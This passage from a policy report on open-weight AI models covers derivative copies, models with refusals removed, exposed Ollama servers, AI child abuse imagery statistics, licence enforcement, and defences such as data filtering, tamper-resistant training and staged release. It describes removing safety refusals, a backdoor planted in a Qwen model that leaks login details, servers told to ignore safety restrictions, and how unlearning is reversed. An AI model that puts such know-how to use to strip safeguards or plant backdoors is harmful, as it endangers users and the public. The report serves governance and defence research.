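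The 2.9% probably understates how many owners upgraded. If someone moved to a new address and installed the latest version there, the study would record a departure and an arrival instead of an upgrade. People may also be quicker to try a better model than to install a security patch. But many owners leave known security holes open for months. A developer therefore can't expect every owner to replace a model because its refusals are too weak, especially since anyone who wants weak refusals has a reason to keep the old one.

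A developer therefore has to find serious faults before it publishes the weights. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find such faults by testing how well the model resisted tampering. Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks, although other open-weight models then available performed about as well. Such tests are useful, but they cover dangers the developer has already thought of. Outside evaluators identified GPT-4o's flattery only after OpenAI had released the update.

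### How a developer loses track of a model

A published model rarely stays in its original form. For example, 10a Labs traced one descendant of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral AI, as it changed hands several times.

If someone uploads an unchanged copy of Mistral's files to another public page, Mistral can recognise it by comparing it with the originals. But Mistral has no record of who downloads that copy unless the hosting site shares that information.

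Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of modified models, to fine-tune a Mistral model to refuse very few requests. The resulting model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, refused about 2.2% of requests in Venice's own tests. Mistral can find the model with a simple search because its name still includes "Mistral". But Mistral didn't choose how it behaves, and users with a complaint would probably go to Venice.

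Other people then made the Venice model easier to run. Compression stores each weight with less precision, so a model needs less memory and fits on cheaper computers. 10a Labs found 73 converted copies of the Venice model on Hugging Face, made by the same volunteers who convert many other models. One of them has published more than 26,000 models and is very unlikely to have examined each one. Mistral could ask a volunteer to remove a particular copy, but that volunteer would have had no part in training the model or changing its behaviour.

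Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, often to add a skill such as reasoning, makes the origin even harder to establish. 10a Labs counted 547 merges involving models without safeguards, most often models based on Mistral's models or Meta's Llama. If someone merged the Venice edition with two other models, the result would have several makers, and a fault might come from any of their models or from the combination.

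At each of these stages, someone can upload the result under a new name without saying where it came from. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for 777 (6.3%) of the 12,360 Hugging Face pages in its dataset. Most were repackaged copies with made-up names and no record of their origin. The share with false or incomplete information could be higher, because the study relied largely on what uploaders wrote.

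Finally, developers build the model into applications. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either Venice's API or this model. They included coding assistants, chatbots and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Some applications in the wider dataset run as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where users may not know which company trained the model. Mistral can see the public projects, as anyone can, but it has no special access to what their users type.

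A copy may also contain something the original developer didn't put there. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and this one revealed a software project's login details. A user could blame Alibaba for a fault it didn't create and couldn't remove.

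Modified models account for a large share of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of general data, and 4% to compressed ones. Models that had been modified at least twice received 7%. Model pages often lacked the information needed, so four trained annotators gathered some of it by hand, but they couldn't easily have spotted a modification that its maker hid.

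### Why deleting the original doesn't remove the copies

Among models without safeguards, 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. The average falls to about 1.9 without one producer, whose 192 models had about 1,800 copies made by other people. Some models may have no copies, and deleting the originals would remove those models from public view.

10a Labs concludes that removing a producer's page does little to reduce the supply. It cites an account that had published 936 compressed copies and disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. Copies made by other people remained. The conclusion is plausible for popular models, but the study didn't check what share of the deleted copies was still available elsewhere.

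But redistribution is concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hub could make these models much less convenient to obtain by acting against a few accounts. Others could probably take over the work, since volunteers already automate much of the conversion. Deleting an account also doesn't remove copies already on users' computers.

### How many models have lost their refusals?

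10a Labs, CBS News and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) each counted models on Hugging Face with weakened or missing safeguards, but the three counts measure different things.

| Source and period | Count | Method | What the count can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, October 2026 | More than 8,000 listings | A search for "abliterated", a common word for models without refusals | How many listings are duplicates, or how many such models have other names |
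| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 pages, including 3,471 original models | Keyword searches and checks of known producers; GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidates | Models on other hubs or private computers; GPT-5's error rate, since nobody checked its sorting by hand |
| Lin and colleagues, up to March 2025 | 11,598 models | Software that learned from a small set of known examples and searched over 700,000 models | Models on other hubs or private computers |

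CBS News's count is the latest and lowest, but its search used only one word, so the low number doesn't mean such models are disappearing. The best available figure for separately modified models is 10a Labs' 3,471, though it counts pages and may include some near-identical models. Such models are a small share of everything on Hugging Face. The 11,598 that Lin and colleagues found were less than 2% of the models they searched.

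Production sped up after a tool that automated the work appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of known producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

A model that its maker calls uncensored may still refuse some requests. In a 2025 study that 10a Labs cites, Sokhansanj found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The number of listed models is also a poor measure of how much they are used. The models Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads, but the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average.

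The GitHub projects give a better idea of what people want these models for. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, and other projects included tools for processing documents and for role-play. No person checked a sample of these classifications, which is also a weakness of the count of models. Together, the projects had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That averages about seven each, so most are probably small.

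New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs thinks the increase had more to do with Ollama making the models easy to use. That fits the timing, but the study can't rule out other causes, such as better models.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as "the tool of choice" for offenders who make such imagery with AI. Offenders can run these models offline, where no provider checks their requests.

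IWF's analysts have read dark-web forums where offenders warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the provider will keep their data and identify them. Some forums ban members who use such services. This is unusually direct evidence that a provider's ability to see requests deters offenders, but it also shows that some offenders respond by moving to models nobody monitors. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models, including some trained to produce likenesses of known victims.

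IWF identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, from 491 reports. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, but the total rose much less, from about 7,000, based on the combined figure of 15,036 for both years in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF says its numbers depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It has since reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

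These figures can't show how much of the imagery came from open-weight models, because IWF doesn't record this. The analysts did notice that several open-source video models released in 2025 quickly became popular with offenders. IWF also can't see what people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks.

The forum members may not be typical either, since people who discuss how to avoid detection are probably more careful than most. OpenAI's child-safety reports suggest that many others still bring prohibited material to a service that monitors them. The evidence that committed offenders prefer open models is fairly strong, but nobody has reliably estimated what proportion do.

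### Servers left open to the internet

Outsiders normally cannot measure private use, but some people connect a model to the internet without a password. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Many online guides explain how to make it available to other machines, and a user who follows them may open it to everyone.

Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the year's addresses appeared on only one day. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security research group SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 servers in 293 days. Both totals cover everything seen over the period, not the number running at any one time. They may also count some machines more than once, because a computer's address can change.

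Both studies recorded which models people had installed. Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2. Meta and Alibaba can learn from this that many people run their models, but not why. Xu and colleagues requested only each server's list of models and software version, and sent no prompts. Anyone who finds an open server can send it requests, so its owner might use it to summarise recipes while a stranger uses it to write spam.

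SentinelLABS found one sign of intent in at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, which had standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safety restrictions. This is certainly an undercount, because the researchers could read only some instructions and the figure leaves out models whose refusals had been removed from the weights. They also couldn't classify the type of network for up to 19% of their sample, so investigators who can see that a server is running may not be able to tell who is responsible for it.

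The scans also miss servers that are behind a firewall, use a different port, or use the newer IPv6 addresses. They cover only Ollama, one of several programs for running models. People who secure their servers don't appear, so the results describe careless owners better than malicious ones.

### What developers can still see, and who can run the largest models

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its usual controls over people who use the model through the developer's own website or API. It may also find faults there that affect everyone who uses the model, and correct them in its next release.

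The people who use the developer's service may behave quite differently from those who run their own copies. If the service handled 90% of all requests to a model, but nine out of ten offenders used private copies, the developer would see most of the model's use but only a tenth of the offenders. If it judged the model's safety by the violations on its own service, it would be far too optimistic.

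Hardware limits who can run a model privately. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, a model needs about half a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters, plus some working space. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops have. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, far more than any ordinary computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

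The available data fit this. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' dataset, and SentinelLABS most often found models with 8 to 14 billion. People who can't afford to buy the hardware for a larger model can rent hardware instead, but they usually need an account with a cloud company. That company could close the account if it learned of a violation, but it may not look at what its customers run and has no particular reason to tell the model's developer.

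The protection also varies by kind of misuse. A state weapons programme can afford the hardware for the largest models, and someone writing scam emails doesn't need it because a small model is good enough. Small models also keep improving. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and noted that the gap had narrowed.

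## Can a licence enforce use rules on a published model?

A developer that can't see or switch off private copies of its model may still have a legal claim against people who misuse them. That claim would come from the licence, which lets others use, change and share the weights and often lists prohibited uses. To enforce that list in court, the developer will probably need a right that the law recognises, a user who has accepted the terms, proof that the user broke them, and a remedy worth the cost of suing.

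### What the licences prohibit

Many popular models come with no use rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow any use. Another 89 (17.8%) had custom licences with use rules, and 17 of Google's Gemma models (3.4%) had a separate use policy. Another 75 had no explicit licence. The percentages are shares of these 500 models, not of downloads or of all models on the site.

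The main licences differ in what they prohibit and in what they ask of people who pass the model on.

| Licence | Prohibited uses | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) | A standard list; one common version includes medical advice | Impose the same restrictions on later recipients |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence (2024) | A long list, including military uses | Pass on the licence; start the names of derivatives with "Llama"; the largest companies need separate permission |
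| Google's Gemma terms (2024) | A separate list | Impose the same restrictions on later recipients |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence (2025) | None | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | Keep the licence text and notices |
| OpenMDW | None | Keep the licence text and notices; anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence |

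In the Gemma terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict a violator's use "remotely or otherwise". It can do that on its own service, but it has no way to restrict a copy on somebody's laptop.

Moonshot's condition is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a product displays the name. But a person who used Kimi K2 to get instructions for a bomb might be committing a crime without breaking the licence, so Moonshot couldn't use the licence against them.

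Some developers publish use rules alongside a licence that contains none. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500. But it releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and neither the licence nor the model pages mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, and its conditions for passing copies on don't limit what people may use the model for. A user who relies on the licence therefore has a good response to a complaint that they broke the policy.

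Apache 2.0 deliberately omits restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. A developer therefore has to choose between a licence that meets this definition and one that prohibits, say, military use.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published OpenMDW in 2025 for developers who want to release a model without use restrictions, and released version 1.1 in May 2026. Older licences such as MIT were written for software and don't mention weights or training data. OpenMDW covers all the parts of a model in one document. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so users don't need to know which of these protects the weights. If none of them does, the developer loses very little, because it wasn't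 trying to stop anyone from using the model. A licence with use rules depends much more on whether any of these laws protects the weights.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Software licences usually rest on copyright. Copying a program without the owner's permission is infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a model's weights are probably not protected by copyright under US law.

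Henderson and Lemley's main reason for doubting that copyright covers model weights is that it requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register pictures made just by typing a prompt, because the person only describes the picture and the software decides how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning an input into an output.

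Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, especially since users copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, and weights aren't.

A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but it probably gathered most of that data from the web with automated tools. It could argue that the weights contain copies of works it owns, but that would be awkward for an AI company because authors are suing AI companies on the same theory about their own work. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that comes with a model, but people can run the weights with other software.

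Klyman also considers it unclear whether copyright covers models, and Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent in 2026. A court might still see enough human creativity in how engineers shape a model's behaviour, but a developer who relied on that would take a considerable risk.

### Copyright claims and contract claims

Even if copyright did protect model weights, breaking a use rule might not infringe it. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises about behaviour. Breaking a condition may infringe copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. In a 2010 case about World of Warcraft, a federal appeals court held that the game's ban on automated players was a covenant, because using one didn't infringe any of the publisher's exclusive rights. A ban on using a model to write scam emails looks like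 a covenant for the same reason.

Whether a licence rests on copyright or contract matters because copyright applies to everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, but someone who finds a copy elsewhere may never see them. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

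Developers try to close this gap with licences that require each recipient to impose the rules on the next. Suppose a university lab accepts a developer's licence, fine-tunes the model and passes it under the same rules to a start-up, which uses it for fraud. The developer has a contract with the lab, which has kept its promise, but may have none with the start-up. Klyman cites an argument that under Responsible AI Licences, the lab wouldn't have to enforce the rules against the start-up and the developer couldn't sue the start-up directly.

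With ordinary open-source software, the developer could sue the start-up for infringement, because anyone who copies the program needs the copyright owner's permission, no matter how many people have passed it on. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the start-up doesn't need the developer's permission to copy them.

A contract claim can also fail against someone who did accept the terms. Contracts in the US come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that recreate a right Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a standard-form licence for a database, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties to it. But in 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, that Google had broken its terms by copying its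 transcriptions. The court held that Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying. A California judge went further in 2024, ruling that X couldn't use its terms to stop another company from collecting and selling public posts.

Under these rulings, Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to hold up in court, because they most resemble a ban on copying. Bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code have a better chance, since they protect privacy and safety. So the rules that matter most for preventing misuse may also be the easiest to defend, at least against someone who accepted them.

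### Proof, remedies and lawsuits

The developer also has to show that a particular person broke the rules. It has no logs of private use, and it can rarely tell from a scam email which model wrote it. A court can order a defendant to hand over records, but only after the developer has identified someone to sue and gathered enough evidence to start a case. The developer has the best chance of proving a breach when a user publishes something, such as a modified model, a product or a research paper.

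A developer that wins in court may not gain much. Damages for breach of contract normally cover the claimant's own loss, not the losses of a scammer's victims, and a developer that gives its model away doesn't lose a fee when a scammer uses it. A copyright owner who registered in time can claim up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement without proving any loss, which is another reason the doubt about copyright matters. A court could also order the user to stop, but the order wouldn't remove copies from anyone else's computer.

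Laws against hacking don't help developers much. In 2021 the US Supreme Court decided that the main federal hacking law doesn't cover people who misuse information they are allowed to access. A developer that publishes its weights has given everyone access to the whole model, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing the model's refusals counts as hacking. US law also forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't violate this law.

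Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use rule when they published their article in December 2024. Developers had had good opportunities to do so, since almost all licences for openly available image models prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people were using the models to make such images. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of several websites that offered to make them, but he relied on California's unfair competition law, not on a developer's licence.

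In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of users over a hosted model, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to create harmful images with OpenAI's technology on Azure. Microsoft could point to a break-in and to records on its own computers. A developer usually has neither when someone misuses a model that anyone may download.

Cost alone probably doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits, since several of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies may not want courts to enforce website terms more strictly, because they collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it. A developer that won a case against someone who misused its model could strengthen the cases of the publishers suing it.

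### The Llama model and China's military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects and described the work in a paper that June. Its six authors came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the army's Academy of Military Science. They didn't say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

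Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke that policy. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

Meta had unusually good evidence in this case because the researchers had named the model in a public paper, but the rest of a legal claim would have been much weaker. Meta would have had to show that it owned a right in the weights or that the researchers had accepted its terms. They might have accepted them on an official download page. But the first version of Llama leaked online in March 2023, and copies of later versions were easy to find, so they could have obtained the model without agreeing to anything. A US court would also have had little power over a Chinese military institute.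 Meta could have declared that the researchers had no licence and told them to delete the model, but it couldn't have checked whether they did.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, use Llama for military purposes. The contractors needed an exception because they were unlikely to ignore the licence's ban on military use. The ban could therefore keep American contractors from using Llama until Meta made the exception, even though it hadn't stopped the Chinese researchers.

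### Do restrictions survive copying?

A later user can hardly agree to a restriction that has disappeared from the model's page. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often restrictions disappear. They collected information on 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,916 original models with use restrictions. They then followed 133,812 descendants of those models through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes.

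The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would still show it after three steps. The researchers also found that the public record was clear enough to work out which rules applied for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% at the seventh step, though the decline in between wasn't steady. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share falls below 20% there. The loss at the first step probably matters more in practice, because few people download models that are many steps from the original.

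Most of the restrictions seem to have been left out rather than openly replaced. In the study's separate analysis of merges with at least one restricted original model, only 6.6% switched to a permissive licence when the originals had conflicting terms, and 4.5% when all of them had restrictions. Missing licence information was the most common problem in later generations. A volunteer who compresses a model, for example, may leave the licence field blank.

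When people do change the licence on a derivative model, they tend to choose a looser one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence switched most often to Apache 2.0 and MIT. Neither licence contains any of Google's prohibitions, so someone who reads only the new licence would conclude that every use is allowed.

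Software that uses a model rarely keeps the restrictions in the model's licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found 136,375 software projects that used any of 9,112 popular models, and compared each project's licence with that of the model it used. In 35.5% of these pairs, the project dropped the model's restrictions by adopting a permissive licence. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that includes use restrictions, the project had a licence of the same kind in only 0.4% of pairs.

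Jewitt and colleagues treat the 35.5% as violations of the models' licences, but that probably overstates the legal problem. A typical project contains only the programmer's own code, which downloads the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The programmer can put an MIT licence on that code without claiming to change the terms of the model. The user may also have to accept the model's licence before the download starts. Still, many users will look only at the project's licence and assume it covers the model too.

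Carelessness seems to explain much of this better than defiance does. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found a solution for 86.4% of the conflicts in software projects. Neither study shows how people used the models. A project can leave out Llama's terms without doing anything they prohibit, and someone who includes the licence can still use the model for fraud.

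### What an unenforced licence can still do

Klyman expects most companies to follow the rules on open-weight models anyway, because they don't want to take a legal risk. A bank's lawyers won't approve a prohibited use just because the developer might lose a lawsuit over it. Many individuals will comply too, since they have no interest in generating prohibited content. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when courts wouldn't enforce it.

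This is a reasonable argument for licences, and Meta's exception for defence contractors is consistent with it. But the companies most likely to obey a licence are the least likely to commit fraud or make abuse imagery. The licence probably has most effect on legal uses that the developer dislikes, such as political campaigning or military work. A company can also avoid the rules by choosing another model. Klyman notes that cautious lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions, which gives developers who want business customers a reason to drop their restrictions.

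Use rules can also deter useful work. Llama 3.2's licence forbids people from deliberately getting around its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. A careful university might cancel such a study to comply with the licence, even though a criminal would ignore the rule.

Licences can protect the developer even when they don't prevent misuse. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if somebody sues Meta over their use of the model. This could help Meta recover money from a large company that accepted the terms, but not from an anonymous scammer.

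A licence can also help a developer get copies removed from websites. Under US copyright law, a site that promptly removes material after a valid complaint is generally protected from liability, so it has good reason to act without waiting for a court. If the uploader objects, the site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. In court, the developer may have to prove that it owns a copyright in the weights.

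In March 2023, Meta sent complaints about unofficial copies of the first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the complaints. The complaints were about unauthorised copying, not how people used the model. Such complaints may still work against an uploader who doesn't contest them, and a site can remove a model under its own rules even if a court wouldn't enforce the developer's licence.

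## What can take the place of monitoring once weights are public?

A licence doesn't help a developer find people who misuse its model in private. Developers and researchers have therefore looked for other ways to do what monitoring, filters and bans do on a hosted service. Some must be applied before release, while the developer still controls the model. Others involve tracing copies afterwards, or relying on the companies that store published models, run them for customers or sell products built on them.

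### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep its usual controls for longer by offering a model through an API before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how this could work. The company, which publishes its own models, would first let security teams use a new model to find weaknesses and fix them. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's computers, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Thinking Machines doesn't promise to publish the weights of every model, and it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

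Z.AI used a short version of this approach in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because it found the model so good at exploiting security flaws. During that time, it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

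A two-week delay gives defenders little time. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.AI listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers could write some of the fixes in two weeks, but users also have to install them, and many owners of Ollama servers left known vulnerabilities unfixed for months. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

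The delay was also temporary. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Staged access can show a developer how people try to misuse a model, so the developer can correct some faults before releasing the weights makes them permanent. But careful offenders may avoid the monitored stage and wait for the weights, as the forum members who distrusted cloud services probably would. A month with little detected misuse on the API is therefore weak evidence that private use will be harmless.

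Some researchers want a longer-lasting stage between an API and full release. A developer could give users most of a model but keep a few of its layers on its own servers, so every request would still pass through them. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in small models. This setup also slows a language model down, because the user's computer and the developer's must exchange data for every word or part of a word. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion.

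### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

On a hosted service, a filter can block outputs that contain dangerous knowledge. If the model never learned that knowledge, the protection remains when the weights are released, and no user can switch it off.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them removed documents about biological threats from the training data. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, which a classifier then checked. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. They also did as well as the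 unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that experiment, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It also threw out many harmless documents.

An attacker could still add the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The text may be harder to get, since 300 million tokens is roughly 2,500 books and the model can't supply knowledge it never had. Removing a trained refusal doesn't require collecting harmful examples because, as Tse and colleagues point out, the model can write them itself.

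But a filtered model can still use knowledge that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text with the answer. A user could supply a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine to find one.

Filtering also works better in some cases than in others. OpenAI found its own version ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think it works best when developers remove most of a scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Computer security is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that all of its improvement came from training after the base was finished. Filtering the base model's training data might not have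 prevented that improvement. Filtering is close to useless against scam emails, which require little more than the ability to write a convincing letter.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" methods train it to lose particular knowledge. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective.

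The results have been disappointing. People who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these defences, the best last several hundred training steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one step often uses many examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, lasted for thousands of steps. Defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

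Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than it removes it. Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods. Someone with a copy of the weights could therefore restore dangerous knowledge without any dangerous text, perhaps even by accident.

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described a different approach on Anthropic's alignment blog. They put selected capabilities into separate modules while training the model, so that the developer can leave a module out of the published version. A company could then offer the complete model to vetted biologists through an API and publish the rest. This might be as durable as filtering, without the cost of training two models. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown the approach only at small scale.

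A safeguard also has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share a modified copy of the model. If it stops 999 out of 1,000 people who try to remove it, the one who succeeds can upload that copy for everyone else. Even if a company needs days to remove the safeguard, thousands of less capable users could then download the result.

### Testing the model that an attacker would make

Before release, a developer also needs to know what the model could do after people modify it. Testing only the original would mostly measure how well it refuses harmful requests.

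*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before publishing the model. For biology, researchers trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

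On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model. Zhang notes that the best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Thinking Machines did a similar test in 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests, then gave them tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that the modified versions were no more helpful than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. These outside tests are valuable because the company's account doesn't give scores and the company had a commercial interest in releasing the models.

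Such tests can miss what people later learn to do with a model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on real software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. These are Z.AI's own figures, but they suggest that further training of the same base more than doubled the score. Someone who had tested GLM-5.2 with a modest amount of fine-tuning could have badly underestimated what further training could make it do. Few attackers could match Z.AI's training, though a government might.

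Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a developer will publish any model that scores no more than two points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge. Ten releases later, the best score could be 20 points higher, although every release passed. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total increase as well as each step.

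Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into zones by the risk from the model and its likely modifications. If that risk is broadly acceptable, the developer can publish the weights. If it's tolerable only with extra precautions, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If it's unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release. Because open-weight developers can't rely on later controls, Tse and colleagues want them to set a lower threshold for dangerous capability than closed developers would.

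Most developers have reported little of this work. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten popular families of language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, only the gpt-oss report described tests of modified versions, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, and Inkling and GLM-5.3 came later, but these methods were not yet standard practice in 2025.

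### Tracing a model or its output

Once a model's weights are public, its developer may want to know whether a text came from the model or whether another company's product runs on it. The methods for finding out differ in whose cooperation they need, and most become less reliable as people modify the model.

| Method | What it can show | Who has to cooperate | What happens when someone changes the model |
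|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark that software adds while the model writes | The text came from a marked system | Whoever runs the model | The user can simply switch it off |
| Watermark trained into the weights | The text came from a marked model | The developer | Common changes can make it undetectable |
| Fingerprint, such as a secret prompt with a known reply | A service runs a version of the developer's model | The developer, and the service has to answer the prompt | It may survive some fine-tuning, but a determined person may remove it |
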